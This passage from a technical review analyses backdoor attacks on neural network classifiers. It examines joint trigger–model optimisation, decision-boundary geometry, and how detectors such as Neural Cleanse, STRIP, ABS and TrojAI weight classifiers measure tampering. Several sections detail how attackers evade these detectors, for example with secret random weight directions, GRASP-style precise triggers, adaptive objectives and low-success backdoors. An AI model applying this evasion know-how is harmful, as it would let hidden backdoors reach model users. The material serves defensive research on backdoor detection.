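Pang and colleagues define d as the number of values in the input, but they plot the effect for d = 50, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. According to the formula, a tiny change to an image that size would remove practically all of the specificity loss. In their measurements, the loss falls much more gradually as the change to the image grows.

A smaller d may be more realistic, because real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet photographs, each with 150,528 values, vary along only 26 to 43 dimensions. Under the formula with z = 0.1, 24% of the specificity loss remains when d is 26, and 10% remains when d is 43.

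Even so, no single dimension fits the measurements. On traffic signs, a fidelity loss of 0.05 removed about half of the specificity loss, which matches a shallow cap in about 25 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a specificity loss of 0.1 removed 0.37 of the fidelity loss, which matches a shallow cap in about four dimensions. The choice of dataset probably doesn't explain the gap, since the network design was the same and CIFAR-10 photographs are hardly simpler than traffic signs. The cap model correctly predicts that the exchange favours the attacker, but it doesn't predict the size of the advantage.

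The assumption of constant density has a similar weakness. Pang and colleagues justify it by saying the cap is tiny, but a cap that small around one test image would rarely contain another. Retraining probably caused most of the accuracy loss they measured by shifting boundaries outside the cap.

A shallow bulge can curve by different amounts in different directions and still shrink at the same rate as a spherical one, provided that it curves towards the same side in all of them. Real boundaries don't seem to do this. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature near 50 test images and found that, at every point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Earlier measurements in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) showed a boundary that was almost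 flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

Flat directions weaken leverage because the bulge keeps the same width in them as it gets lower. If a bulge in 50 dimensions curved in only ten directions and kept a fixed width in the others, a tenth of the image change would leave 53% of the specificity loss instead of 7%. However, these studies measured networks without planted bulges, and an attacker's retraining could produce a different shape.

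Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter near test images. It should therefore flatten a planted bulge too, but many of the prepared images still worked after retraining. Either the retraining didn't reach the bulges, or the altered regions have some other shape.

### One trigger for many images

The experiments behind both effects altered each target image individually. A backdoor usually needs one trigger that works on many images, which a small bulge around one image can't provide.

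Pang and colleagues compared joint optimisation with TrojanNN, which tunes its trigger only once, using shared triggers. On the traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, joint optimisation's attack success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's. They also found that a slightly more opaque trigger could be much smaller. But size and opacity both affect how visible the trigger is, so this trade-off is between two parts of the fidelity loss. It doesn't show that a slightly more visible trigger greatly reduces the disturbance to the model.

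In *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022) more directly tested combining a shared trigger with a small change to the model. Their attacker changes a model already in use by flipping individual bits of its weights in the computer's memory. The trigger applies the same faint noise and slight pixel shifts to every image. They compared the trigger alone on an unmodified model, a two-stage attack that optimised the trigger before choosing the bits, and an attack that optimised both together. They kept clean accuracy similar in the two attacks that changed the model. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the network design in brackets.

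| Dataset | Trigger alone | Two stages | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-18) | 70.5 | 89.2 | 95.2 |
| House numbers (VGG-16) | 64.7 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-16) | 87.0 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 90.9 | 93.2 | 94.1 |

On ImageNet, joint optimisation flipped ten of the model's 88 million bits, which raised attack success by almost 25 points and lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 68.6%. Most of the gain came from changing the model at all, since the two-stage attack added 18.7 points and joint optimisation added another 6.0. On CIFAR-10, joint optimisation was less than one point better than the two-stage attack.

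The trigger alone did well because a single pattern can fool an unmodified network on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) traces this weakness to the curvature of the network's decision boundary, and the measurements in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* suggest that the most curved directions are similar across images. An attacker who points a shared trigger in one of these directions needs only a small change to the model.

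In Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a small change to the model could not make up for a much weaker trigger. When they halved the maximum strength of the trigger's noise, attack success fell from 94.1% to 35.5%. At a quarter of the original strength, it was 10.4%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Their attacker could flip only about ten of the model's bits, so these results don't show what a supplier who can retrain the whole model could do. In a later comparison of attacks, Pang and colleagues found that a one-pixel trigger often succeeded more than 95% of the time.

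Theories of shared triggers explain differently why a small trigger can do little harm to the model. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed an attacker who adds the same change to some of the training images and relabels them. They proved that, for a given size, the best trigger points in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. Triggered images then lie well away from clean ones, so a flexible model can learn to treat them differently without changing how it treats clean images. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can succeed. This contradicts the cap model's assumption of constant density, because the attacker gains from directions in which the density falls quickly.

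In the same theory, a stronger trigger also does less harm to clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues doubled the brightness of a small patch on CIFAR-10 images, attack success rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%. This exchanges fidelity for specificity using a shared trigger, without needing a bulge around each image.

Two later papers support the claim that the trigger's direction matters. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, varied the direction of a trigger while training a network on two CIFAR-10 classes, and found that the attack worked best in directions in which the images varied least. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, studied the extreme case of a linear model whose clean data have no component in one direction. They proved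 that a single poisoned training sample in that direction can plant a backdoor without changing the model's output on any clean input. The specificity loss is then zero, so a larger change to the input cannot reduce it.

Measurements of backdoored networks also suggest that a shared trigger doesn't rely on small, sharp bulges. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) added random noise to clean and triggered images and recorded how often the predicted class changed. It changed less often for triggered images than for clean ones, and least often for the most successful triggers. If the triggered images were at the tips of small bulges, they would lie right beside the boundary, and noise should often change their class. The attacks used fixed triggers, so images with a jointly optimised trigger, which the attacker has made as faint as possible, could lie closer to the boundary.

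## Why checking the model or the input alone can miss the backdoor

In the leverage effect, the attacker exchanges one loss for another: the input moves a little further, and the model's behaviour on other inputs changes much less. Detectors measure different things, such as the size of a recovered trigger or the entropy of blended images. The claim that joint optimisation can also get past detectors rests on three premises:

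1. A detector measures one quantity and raises an alarm only when that quantity crosses a threshold.
2. An attacker who optimises the trigger and the model together can improve the quantity that one detector measures by letting another get worse.
3. The thresholds leave enough room for the attack to work without setting off an alarm in either place.

If all three hold, model inspection and input filtering can both miss a working backdoor. An attacker who knows the defender uses only one check doesn't need all three. If the defender only inspects the model, the attacker can move most of the change into the input, and if the defender only filters inputs, the attacker can move most of it into the weights. Staying under both thresholds matters when the attacker doesn't know which check to expect, or expects both.

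### What a detector measures

The three detectors from 2019 each reduce their evidence to one number. Neural Cleanse uses the anomaly index, STRIP uses average entropy, and ABS uses the share of images on which its recovered pattern works. All three examine the model and its inputs together. Neural Cleanse, for example, tries out changes to inputs, and STRIP runs each input through the altered model. They are limited by missing information, because someone inspecting the model has the weights but doesn't know the trigger. Someone filtering inputs may have a triggered one without knowing which part of the model's behaviour the attacker added.

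A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which quantity it uses. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, studied models from TrojAI, a US government programme that ran competitions in backdoor detection. In a set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights was so similar in clean and backdoored models that a detector based on it was right only half the time, even though a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A detector given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time.

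They did much better with a classifier trained on individual weights from many labelled models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives its AUC for the same competition round as 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like the other detectors, this classifier examined only the weights, so checking the model alone can work, at least when the attacker hasn't optimised the weights against the check.

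### Moving the change where the detector doesn't look

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of an attack that leaves the distribution of a detector's measurements unchanged. The data are points in a plane that form two clusters, one for each class. The detector has the training data and knows how clean data are distributed, but it measures the points along only one direction, which the attacker knows. For each sample to be poisoned, the attacker reverses the label and shifts the point in a way that preserves the distribution of the measurements. The rest of the shift is in the direction that the detector ignores.

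Pichler and colleagues simulated 150 training samples and poisoned half of them. The poisoned data moved the boundary between the classes, but the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise an alarm. A detector that also measured the other direction could have found the shift.

Joint optimisation gives the attacker more freedom to evade a detector, because they can change both the trigger and the model's weights. If they know what quantity the detector measures, they can add it to the objective as another penalty. Otherwise, they can still adjust the penalties on changes to the input and the model.

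However, a small rise in one detector's reading may not produce a large fall in another's. The proposition behind the leverage effect compares how far an image moves with the volume of a bulge in the decision boundary, and it doesn't cover anomaly indices or entropies.

### A linear illustration

The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows how two changes can each look harmless and still have a large effect together. A linear model multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·x. If an attacker changes the weights by Δ and the input by r, the score becomes

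(w + Δ)·(x + r) = w·x + w·r + Δ·x + Δ·r

The term w·r is the trigger's effect on an unaltered model, Δ·x is the effect of the altered weights on an ordinary input, and Δ·r appears only when the altered model receives an input containing the trigger.

Suppose the input has a million coordinates, each random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The natural weights all have a magnitude of 0.001 and random signs. The attacker adds 0.0002 to every weight and 0.02 to every coordinate of a triggered input.

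| Term | What it measures | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| w·x | ordinary score | 1 |
| w·r | trigger on the unaltered model | 0.02 |
| Δ·x | altered weights on an ordinary input | 0.2 |
| Δ·r | trigger and altered weights together | 4 |

The first three terms are random and average out to about zero, but the last is always 4 because it adds up a million tiny products that all have the same sign. The triggered input's score is therefore about four standard deviations above normal, even though each coordinate has moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. The sum of the squared coordinates, a simple measure of how unusual the whole input is, rises by about 400, which is less than its normal variation of about 1,400. The score itself is unusual here, but in a real classifier any genuine member of a class should also get a high score for that class.

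Trigger inversion doesn't reveal the change to the weights either. Suppose the defender looks for the smallest input change that raises the score by 4, moving every coordinate up or down by the same amount. The best choice is to move each coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign. The total size of the weights is 1,000, so the amount required is 4 / 1,000, or 0.004. After the attack, about half the weights have grown to 0.0012 and the rest have shrunk to 0.0008. The total is still about 1,000, so the search finds 0.004 again and never reaches the planted trigger, which is five times as large.

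The same calculation shows that an attacker who knows the weights could apply the 0.004 change to the unaltered model and wouldn't need a backdoor. The example therefore explains how a search for small triggers can miss a planted one, but not why anyone would plant it. In real networks the attacker can gain more from changing the model, as in the bit-flipping attack on ImageNet by Bai and colleagues.

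#### Keeping the direction secret

If the attacker added the same amount to every weight and every input coordinate, a defender could catch both changes by taking averages. The average of a million natural weights with random signs is typically about 0.000001 away from zero. After the attack it would be 0.0002 away, about 200 times as far. The average coordinate of a triggered input would be 20 times its normal distance from zero.

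The attacker can prevent this by choosing a secret random list of plus and minus signs and applying it to both Δ and r. Each product of a weight change and an input change is still positive, so the trigger still adds 4, but both averages look ordinary. The natural weights must also vary in size, as they do in real networks. If they were all exactly 0.001, the new values of 0.0012 and 0.0008 would reveal the attack.

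A defender who knows Δ can still detect the trigger easily by projecting each input onto Δ, that is, by adding up the input's coordinates with the attacker's signs. Ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along this direction, and a triggered input is 20 standard deviations from the mean. A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can find Δ by subtraction. Without that copy, the defender sees only w + Δ and can't tell which part the attacker added.

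A defender can learn about tampering without an exact reference model. The TrojAI classifier learned from labelled examples which weights tend to differ in backdoored models. On a set of question-answering models, Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 when the classifier first subtracted a shared reference model and 0.90 when it didn't. But the labelled examples have to resemble the attack. If every attacker drew a new list of random signs, examples from earlier attacks wouldn't help predict the signs in the next one.

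In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor real image classifiers. They optimise a faint trigger, change some weights in the final layers along a secret random direction, and add random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images with each of three network designs. Across three datasets, Neural Cleanse and two later inspection methods had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choudhary and colleagues did not tune the attack to evade these methods. But the attack also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer with a test set could well notice a fall at the upper end of that range.

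#### What the example leaves out

In the linear example, the altered weights add a spread of 0.2 to ordinary scores, and the triggered input stands out by 20 standard deviations along Δ. The backdoor's effect is the product of the two, 4, so an attacker who halves the weight change has to double the trigger to keep the same effect. Both changes are harder to detect when they are spread over more coordinates. With 100 coordinates instead of a million, the same trigger would have to move each one by two standard deviations, which would be easy to see.

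The trigger is also well hidden only when the defender checks inputs one at a time. Averaging a set of triggered inputs mostly cancels their random noise but keeps the shared trigger. In this example, the average of 20 triggered inputs has a sum of squares nearly six standard deviations above normal, and the defender can calculate it without knowing Δ. The test weakens quickly as the share of clean inputs grows. With one triggered input in a hundred, the defender would need to average about 100,000 inputs to see a shift of even three standard deviations. A trigger that differs from image to image, like LIRA's, may not leave a shared pattern.

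The idea that many tiny changes add up in a linear model comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used it to explain why networks are so easy to fool. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones, so the formula can't predict how large a trigger a real network needs. But it does show which term an attacker can enlarge by making the two changes match, and an optimiser can look for similar matches in a nonlinear network.

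### Room under the threshold

A defender can't set thresholds as low as they like, because clean models and clean inputs vary too. ABS and Neural Cleanse both gave suspicious readings for some clean models or classes. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop natural backdoors, which an attacker may be able to exploit like planted ones. Natural backdoors also force the defender to choose between a stricter threshold that raises more false alarms and a looser one that could miss more planted backdoors.

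False alarms are a particular problem when backdoors are rare. If one in every 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor and a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the defender would have to investigate about 50 clean models for each backdoored one. The defender would then be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging a model.

It is often hard to judge from published results how much room a defence leaves an attacker. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, without a false-positive rate for clean ones. A detection rate of 95% means little if the same threshold also flags half of all clean models. The attacker's room depends on the threshold a defender can use without too many false alarms, which may be looser than the one used in a test.

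### Attacks that ignored the detectors

Pang and colleagues tested whether the trade-off between fidelity and specificity also applies to detectors. They attacked individual images so that the model assigned each one a chosen class with a confidence of 0.75, and they did not adapt the attacks to any detector. They varied only how the attack was divided between the image and the model.

Two of the detectors check inputs. Manifold projection uses one network to move an input closer to ordinary images and another to tell ordinary inputs from altered ones. Randomised smoothing averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of the input, and flags the input if the gap between the two most likely classes is too large. The third detector, curvature profiling, checks the model by measuring how sharply the loss curves around an input. If an attacker has extended the decision boundary to reach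 one particular image, the loss should curve unusually sharply near that image.

The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught. At a fidelity loss of 0, the attacker changes only the model.

| Detector | ImageNet subset, fidelity loss 0 | ImageNet subset, fidelity loss 0.35 | CIFAR-10, fidelity loss 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold projection (input) | 17% | 53% | 29% |
| Randomised smoothing (input) | 16% | 47% | 43% |
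| Curvature profiling (model) | 63% | 44% | 29% |

As the attacker moved more of the change into the image, the input detectors caught more attacks and the model detector caught fewer. This supports the premise that an attacker can reduce the quantity one detector relies on by increasing the quantity another relies on. On the ImageNet subset, though, the model detector's detection rate fell by only 19 percentage points, while the rate for manifold projection rose by 36 points. A small fidelity loss had greatly reduced specificity loss, but it didn't greatly reduce detection.

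The attacker did better on CIFAR-10, where a moderate fidelity loss was enough to make each of the three detectors miss more than half of the attacks. But different detectors can catch different attacks. If manifold projection and curvature profiling made independent errors, at least one of them would have caught about half the CIFAR-10 attacks. On the same assumption, the two together would have caught 69% of the ImageNet attacks when only the model changed and 74% at a fidelity loss of 0.35. The real errors may not be independent, and some of these detections may be luck. At a fidelity loss of 0 the image is unaltered, so the 17% for manifold projection probably reflects its false alarms.

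The test also lets the model detector, curvature profiling, examine the model around the images that the attacker targeted. Someone inspecting a downloaded model before use wouldn't know which images those are, so the 63% at a fidelity loss of 0 is probably optimistic for that kind of inspection. Results for attacks on single images also provide little evidence about a trigger that works on many.

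### Attacks tuned to the detectors

Pang and colleagues tuned their attack to Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS when they tested backdoors with a shared trigger. In each test, they compared it with TrojanNN, which uses a frozen trigger. The results therefore apply to an attacker who knows which detector the defender uses, and they can't show how well joint optimisation hides a backdoor by itself.

The researchers tuned the attack on Neural Cleanse and STRIP to evade both at once. For STRIP, they blended triggered images with clean ones during training and rewarded the model for uncertain predictions on the blends, which removes the confident predictions that STRIP detects. For Neural Cleanse, they penalised the total size of the trigger's mask.

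On German traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image, the Neural Cleanse anomaly index was more than 2 lower for the tuned attack than for TrojanNN. The usual threshold is 2, so a drop of 2 would take a class with an index of 3.5 below the threshold but leave one with an index of 5 above it. STRIP's F1 score was also more than 0.3 lower. This score combines the share of triggered inputs that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

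The change for STRIP is easy to explain, but the one for Neural Cleanse is puzzling. Neural Cleanse flags a class when the mask it recovers for that class is unusually small, so a penalty on large masks should make the target class look more suspicious. Yet the anomaly measure fell. The optimised trigger may have relied more on weaknesses the network already had, and so changed the model less, or it may have been harder for the search to recover. Pang and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

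To evade ABS, Pang and colleagues added ABS's search objective to the losses for both the trigger and the model. On CIFAR-10, ABS detected TrojanNN almost every time, but its detection rate for the tuned attack dropped to 40% once the trigger was 40% as wide as the image. This rate is the "maximum re-mask accuracy", which appears to be the share of images on which the recovered pattern works, not the share of models that ABS caught. On that reading, 40% would still be a clear success for the attacker, because backdoored models in the original ABS study scored at least 77%. Pang and colleagues also wrote their own version of ABS, which they say may differ from the original.

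In all three comparisons, the new attack differs from TrojanNN in two ways. It optimises the trigger and the model together, and it includes the detector in its objective. A fairer test of joint optimisation would give TrojanNN the same knowledge of the detector and have it tune its trigger once, then retrain the model with the same penalties. Some of the new attack's advantage might remain, because a frozen trigger gives the attacker less to adjust, but we can't tell from these results how much.

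### What hiding costs the attacker

A backdoor that resists a detector can still be caught. The tuned backdoor lowered the detectors' scores, but not all of them fell to chance level, and STRIP still catches some jointly optimised backdoors that the attacker hasn't tuned against it. Single checks can also work well against ordinary backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI rounds.

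The main objection to the argument is that its second premise also helps the defender. If an attacker can hide from one detector only by becoming more visible to another, then a defence that forces the attacker to hide from the first makes the attack easier for the second to catch. In tests by Pang and colleagues, moving the change into ImageNet images made the input detectors more successful, and the attack on ABS worked best with a large trigger. A square 40% as wide as the image covers 16% of it, which a person might notice unless it is very transparent.

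In the linear example, the backdoor escapes detection mainly because the defender doesn't know the secret direction, and less because the changes are small. If the defender knew it, the attacker would have to make the weight change almost seven times larger to bring a triggered input down from 20 standard deviations to 3. The altered weights would then add a spread of 1.3 to ordinary scores, which is more than their natural spread of 1, and the model would no longer behave normally.

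Making the trigger more precise can have a similar drawback for the attacker. In *BELT* (2023), the attacker trains the model on inputs that contain incomplete versions of the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the backdoor responds only to something close to the full trigger. This makes it harder for a defender to find a substitute pattern that also works. But *BELT* notes that a defender could add noise to every input, which may spoil a trigger that has to be nearly exact.

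A defender who checks only the model gains nothing if hiding the backdoor there makes it easier to spot in the input. Some attackers can also hide the backdoor from a detector's summary score without moving the evidence far. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted a trusted base model from small language models and used the difference to rank every word fragment as a possible trigger, based on its highest score across several places in the network. When the attacker added a penalty on these scores to the training objective, the method no longer ranked the trigger first for either of the two backdoors tested, and attack success stayed at 100%. In each of the eight penalised models, though, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the individual places. A defender could recover that evidence by reporting several candidates for each model,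 but would then have more false alarms to check.

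## How much an attacker gains by adapting to a known defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises against a particular defence. Published results often mix the benefit of adapting with the benefit of joint optimisation, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, where Pang and colleagues tuned only their own attack to the detectors. The difference matters to a defender because adapting requires some knowledge of the defence, which the defender may be able to withhold, while an attacker can fit a trigger and a model to each other without knowing anything about the defender.

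### Joint optimisation on its own

Pang and colleagues implemented 12 attacks and 15 defences for image classifiers in TROJANZOO, their platform from December 2020. They trained ten backdoored models for each attack and setting and averaged the results.

Three versions of the BadNets attack were compared to isolate the effect of tuning the trigger. The first kept the trigger fixed, the second tuned it once before training the model, and the third optimised the trigger and the model jointly. None used information about a defence. The choice of version mattered most when the trigger was faint. At a transparency of 0.9, where the trigger supplies only a tenth of each pixel's colour, joint optimisation raised attack success by over 60% compared with the fixed trigger.

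The gain from adapting depends heavily on how successful the other attacks already are. The table gives attack success rates in percent from the platform's main comparison.

| Trigger and dataset | BadNets | TrojanNN | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels, opaque, ImageNet subset | 90.0 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| 3 by 3 pixels, 80% transparent, CIFAR-10 | 72.4 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 7 by 7 pixels, 80% transparent, ImageNet subset | 11.4 | 11.6 | 96.6 |

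The last trigger is faint and covers a thousandth of the image. With this trigger, BadNets and TrojanNN did little better than guessing among the ten classes, so TrojanNN, which tunes the trigger once, gained almost nothing over BadNets, which does not tune it. With an opaque trigger, joint optimisation was only about three points better than TrojanNN.

Once a customer has the model, an attack that optimises the trigger and model together can work better or worse than other attacks. When the customer retrained the whole CIFAR-10 model, the joint attack still worked on 88.7% of triggered images, compared with 30.4% for BadNets and 27.1% for TrojanNN. But when the attacker had only ImageNet pictures and the customer's task was CIFAR-10, the joint attack worked on 14.3% of triggered images, compared with 77.0% for BadNets. Pang and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks overfit the data the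 attacker used.

### Harder for some detectors, easier for others

Pang and colleagues also ran detectors on attacks that had not been adapted to evade them. The table shows the anomaly index for three model inspection methods and the share of triggered inputs that STRIP caught. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties that narrow the search for a trigger.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | STRIP |
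|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 | 7% |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 | 2.49 | 4.16 | 13% |
| Joint optimisation | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 | 99% |

Joint optimisation lowered the anomaly index below the usual threshold of 2 on both Neural Cleanse and TABOR, without using information about either defence. The TABOR score is an average and is close to the threshold, so TABOR may well have flagged some of the individual models. ABS detected the joint attack about as clearly as it detected BadNets. Two other inspection methods gave every attack, including BadNets, an index below 2, so their failure to flag the joint attack is not evidence that it is stealthy.

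The masks that Neural Cleanse recovered help to explain its lower score. The real trigger covered nine pixels. For BadNets, the recovered mask had a size of 5.0 and its overlap with the real trigger was 55%, measured as the pixels in both masks divided by the pixels in either. For the joint attack, the recovered mask had a size of 8.6 and the overlap was 13%. The search had found a pattern that was less suspicious because it was larger, and that was mostly in a different place from the real trigger. This supports the idea that a jointly optimised trigger is harder for the search to recover.

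STRIP's result goes the other way because blending an input with a clean image in equal parts halves the trigger's strength. For most attacks, success fell sharply once the trigger was more than 60% transparent, so an ordinary opaque trigger is close to failing at half strength. If it fails in the blends, STRIP accepts the input. A jointly optimised trigger can work at a tenth of full strength, so it still controls the model's predictions on the blends and keeps their entropy low. The trigger's resistance to weakening lets the attacker make it fainter, but also lets STRIP detect it.

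Another result suggests that the attack's strength is what matters here, whichever method produces it. Latent Backdoor, which optimises the model's internal representations, also succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 image, and STRIP caught 91% of its triggered inputs.

The 7% for BadNets needs some caution because Pang and colleagues set STRIP to reject 5% of clean inputs, so catching 7% of triggered ones is hardly better than rejecting inputs at random. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, STRIP caught nearly all the triggered inputs from simple backdoors. The platform's version of STRIP, or the small triggers it used, must account for part of the difference. The triggers in this test were also opaque, whereas joint optimisation improved attack success most when triggers were faint.

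These 2020 results are for detectors published in 2019, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because few later studies have tested an unadapted joint attack against so many detectors.

### Adding the defence to the objective

Pang and colleagues then adapted the joint attack to each of four defences: STRIP, ABS, adversarial retraining and manifold projection. The defender used manifold projection here to clean inputs instead of flagging them. The attacker took account of each defence while training the model, and the adapted attack did better in all four tests.

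With a trigger of 6 by 6 pixels, adapting to STRIP reduced the share of triggered inputs it caught by more than 85 percentage points. Joint optimisation alone had made the attack far easier for STRIP to catch, so the whole benefit against this filter came from adapting. Against Neural Cleanse, the anomaly index was already below 2 without adapting.

Against manifold projection, adapting raised attack success by 80% with the same size of trigger. This gain is hard to interpret because, in the platform's main comparison, manifold projection lowered the unadapted attack's success only from 100% to 84%. A success rate of 84% can't rise by 80%, so the two tests must have used different settings, and the gain must depend strongly on those settings.

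In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, images that the attacker had prepared individually often still fooled the model after adversarial retraining. But for a backdoor with a shared trigger, retraining lowered the unadapted joint attack's success by almost 90 points, although it also reduced clean accuracy by about 11 points. An attacker who adapts can train the backdoored model to resist adversarial examples from the start, so the customer's retraining has little left to correct and the backdoor largely survives.

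To adapt, an attacker has to know what kind of defence to expect, though not always its exact details. Against manifold projection, the attacker trained a stand-in for the defender's cleaning network. Pang and colleagues did not report how much the stand-in could differ from that network before the attack stopped working.

The attacker also benefits from a larger trigger, which gives the optimiser more pixels to adjust. A 6-by-6 trigger covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, four times the area of a 3-by-3 one. A model adapted to STRIP ignores weakened copies of the trigger, so the attacker has to present it at close to full strength and loses much of the faintness that joint optimisation had made possible. Hiding from one defence can also expose the backdoor to another. For example, ABS flagged the models that the researchers had adapted to STRIP.

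### Why trigger inversion works, and when it fails

Trigger inversion became the leading approach after 2020. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient Shaping* that inversion methods had won nine of 11 rounds in the TrojAI competitions. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. Zhu and colleagues asked why inversion works so well and whether an attacker could stop it from working.

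Researchers argue that most triggers still work when slightly altered. For example, a model that has learned to respond to a yellow square usually also responds to a slightly different yellow square. They measured this tolerance as the trigger's effective radius, the smallest change to its pixels that stops the model from giving the target class, averaged over many images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including LIRA, differences in the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected the attacks.

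Inversion methods use gradient descent on the loss. A tolerant trigger creates a wide valley in the loss, which the search can reach from many starting points. A precise trigger creates a narrow valley, which the search may miss because it starts too far away for the gradient to lead there or takes a step so large that it jumps across.

A simple model shows how much the width can matter. Suppose that a search outside the valley has a probability p of entering it at each step, and never leaves once it is inside. The probability that it is still outside after n steps is

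(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the search finds the valley within 100 steps about 63% of the time. If the valley is narrower and p is 0.1%, it succeeds only about 10% of the time. Zhu and colleagues base a theorem on the same kind of model, but their formula for the probability of success falls below zero as the number of steps grows, so it can't be correct as printed. The simpler calculation above supports their conclusion, at least for a search in one dimension.

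The GRASP attack makes a trigger less tolerant of changes by training the model to ignore slightly altered versions of it. BELT uses a similar idea. GRASP works with many existing triggers and only requires the attacker to contribute training data. The attacker has to expect some kind of trigger inversion, but doesn't need to know which method the defender will use.

Zhu and colleagues tested GRASP with a BadNets trigger and with one produced by joint optimisation. This comes close to the comparison that earlier tests lacked, because it varies the two gains separately. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. K-arm and Pixel (the method by Tao and colleagues) are later inversion methods.

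| Detector | BadNets | Joint optimisation | BadNets with GRASP | Joint optimisation with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| K-arm | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Pixel | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Joint optimisation alone lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.20. Against the first three detectors, GRASP lowered it more, even with the simple BadNets trigger, and adding joint optimisation to GRASP helped the attacker little or not at all. K-arm detected the combination more easily than it detected BadNets with GRASP. The two gains added up only against Pixel, which still detected the combined attack much better than chance.

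The table is limited evidence about joint optimisation, for two reasons. With GRASP, the attacker freezes the trigger and plants it by poisoning data, so an ordinary training run sets the final weights and part of the fit between trigger and model may be lost. It is also unclear how many models each AUC is based on. Zhu and colleagues describe training two backdoored and two clean models for each combination of attack, dataset and network, which is too few to produce an AUC such as 0.68. Differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

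A defender might respond by searching more carefully. Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with three optimisers and with steps as small as a tenth of the usual minimum, but its AUC for BadNets with GRASP was still only about 0.55 with the smallest steps. The defender could also start the search from many more patterns, but each one adds computing time.

An attacker appears to give up less by using GRASP than by adapting to STRIP. As with BELT, added noise could disable a very precise trigger. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this would work without harming normal accuracy if the effective radius fell below the model's tolerance for changes to ordinary images, but the radius stayed above that level in their tests. The trigger also survived changes in image quality about as well as it did without GRASP. Attack success under the strongest brightness change was 69% with GRASP and 75% without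 it, while under strong image compression it was slightly higher with GRASP.

Hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector doesn't always make it more visible to others. Zhu and colleagues tested five methods that examine weights or internal activity, on three datasets each, and GRASP never raised the AUC by more than 0.01. But most of those AUCs were already below 0.75, so these detectors were weak against the attacks even without GRASP.

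### Backdoors that usually fail

An attacker can also evade detection by accepting a lower attack success rate. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, start with a strong backdoor and then partly train it away, until the trigger works on only a small share of images. Clean accuracy hardly changes. They define a low success rate as one below a chosen limit, but don't specify the limit.

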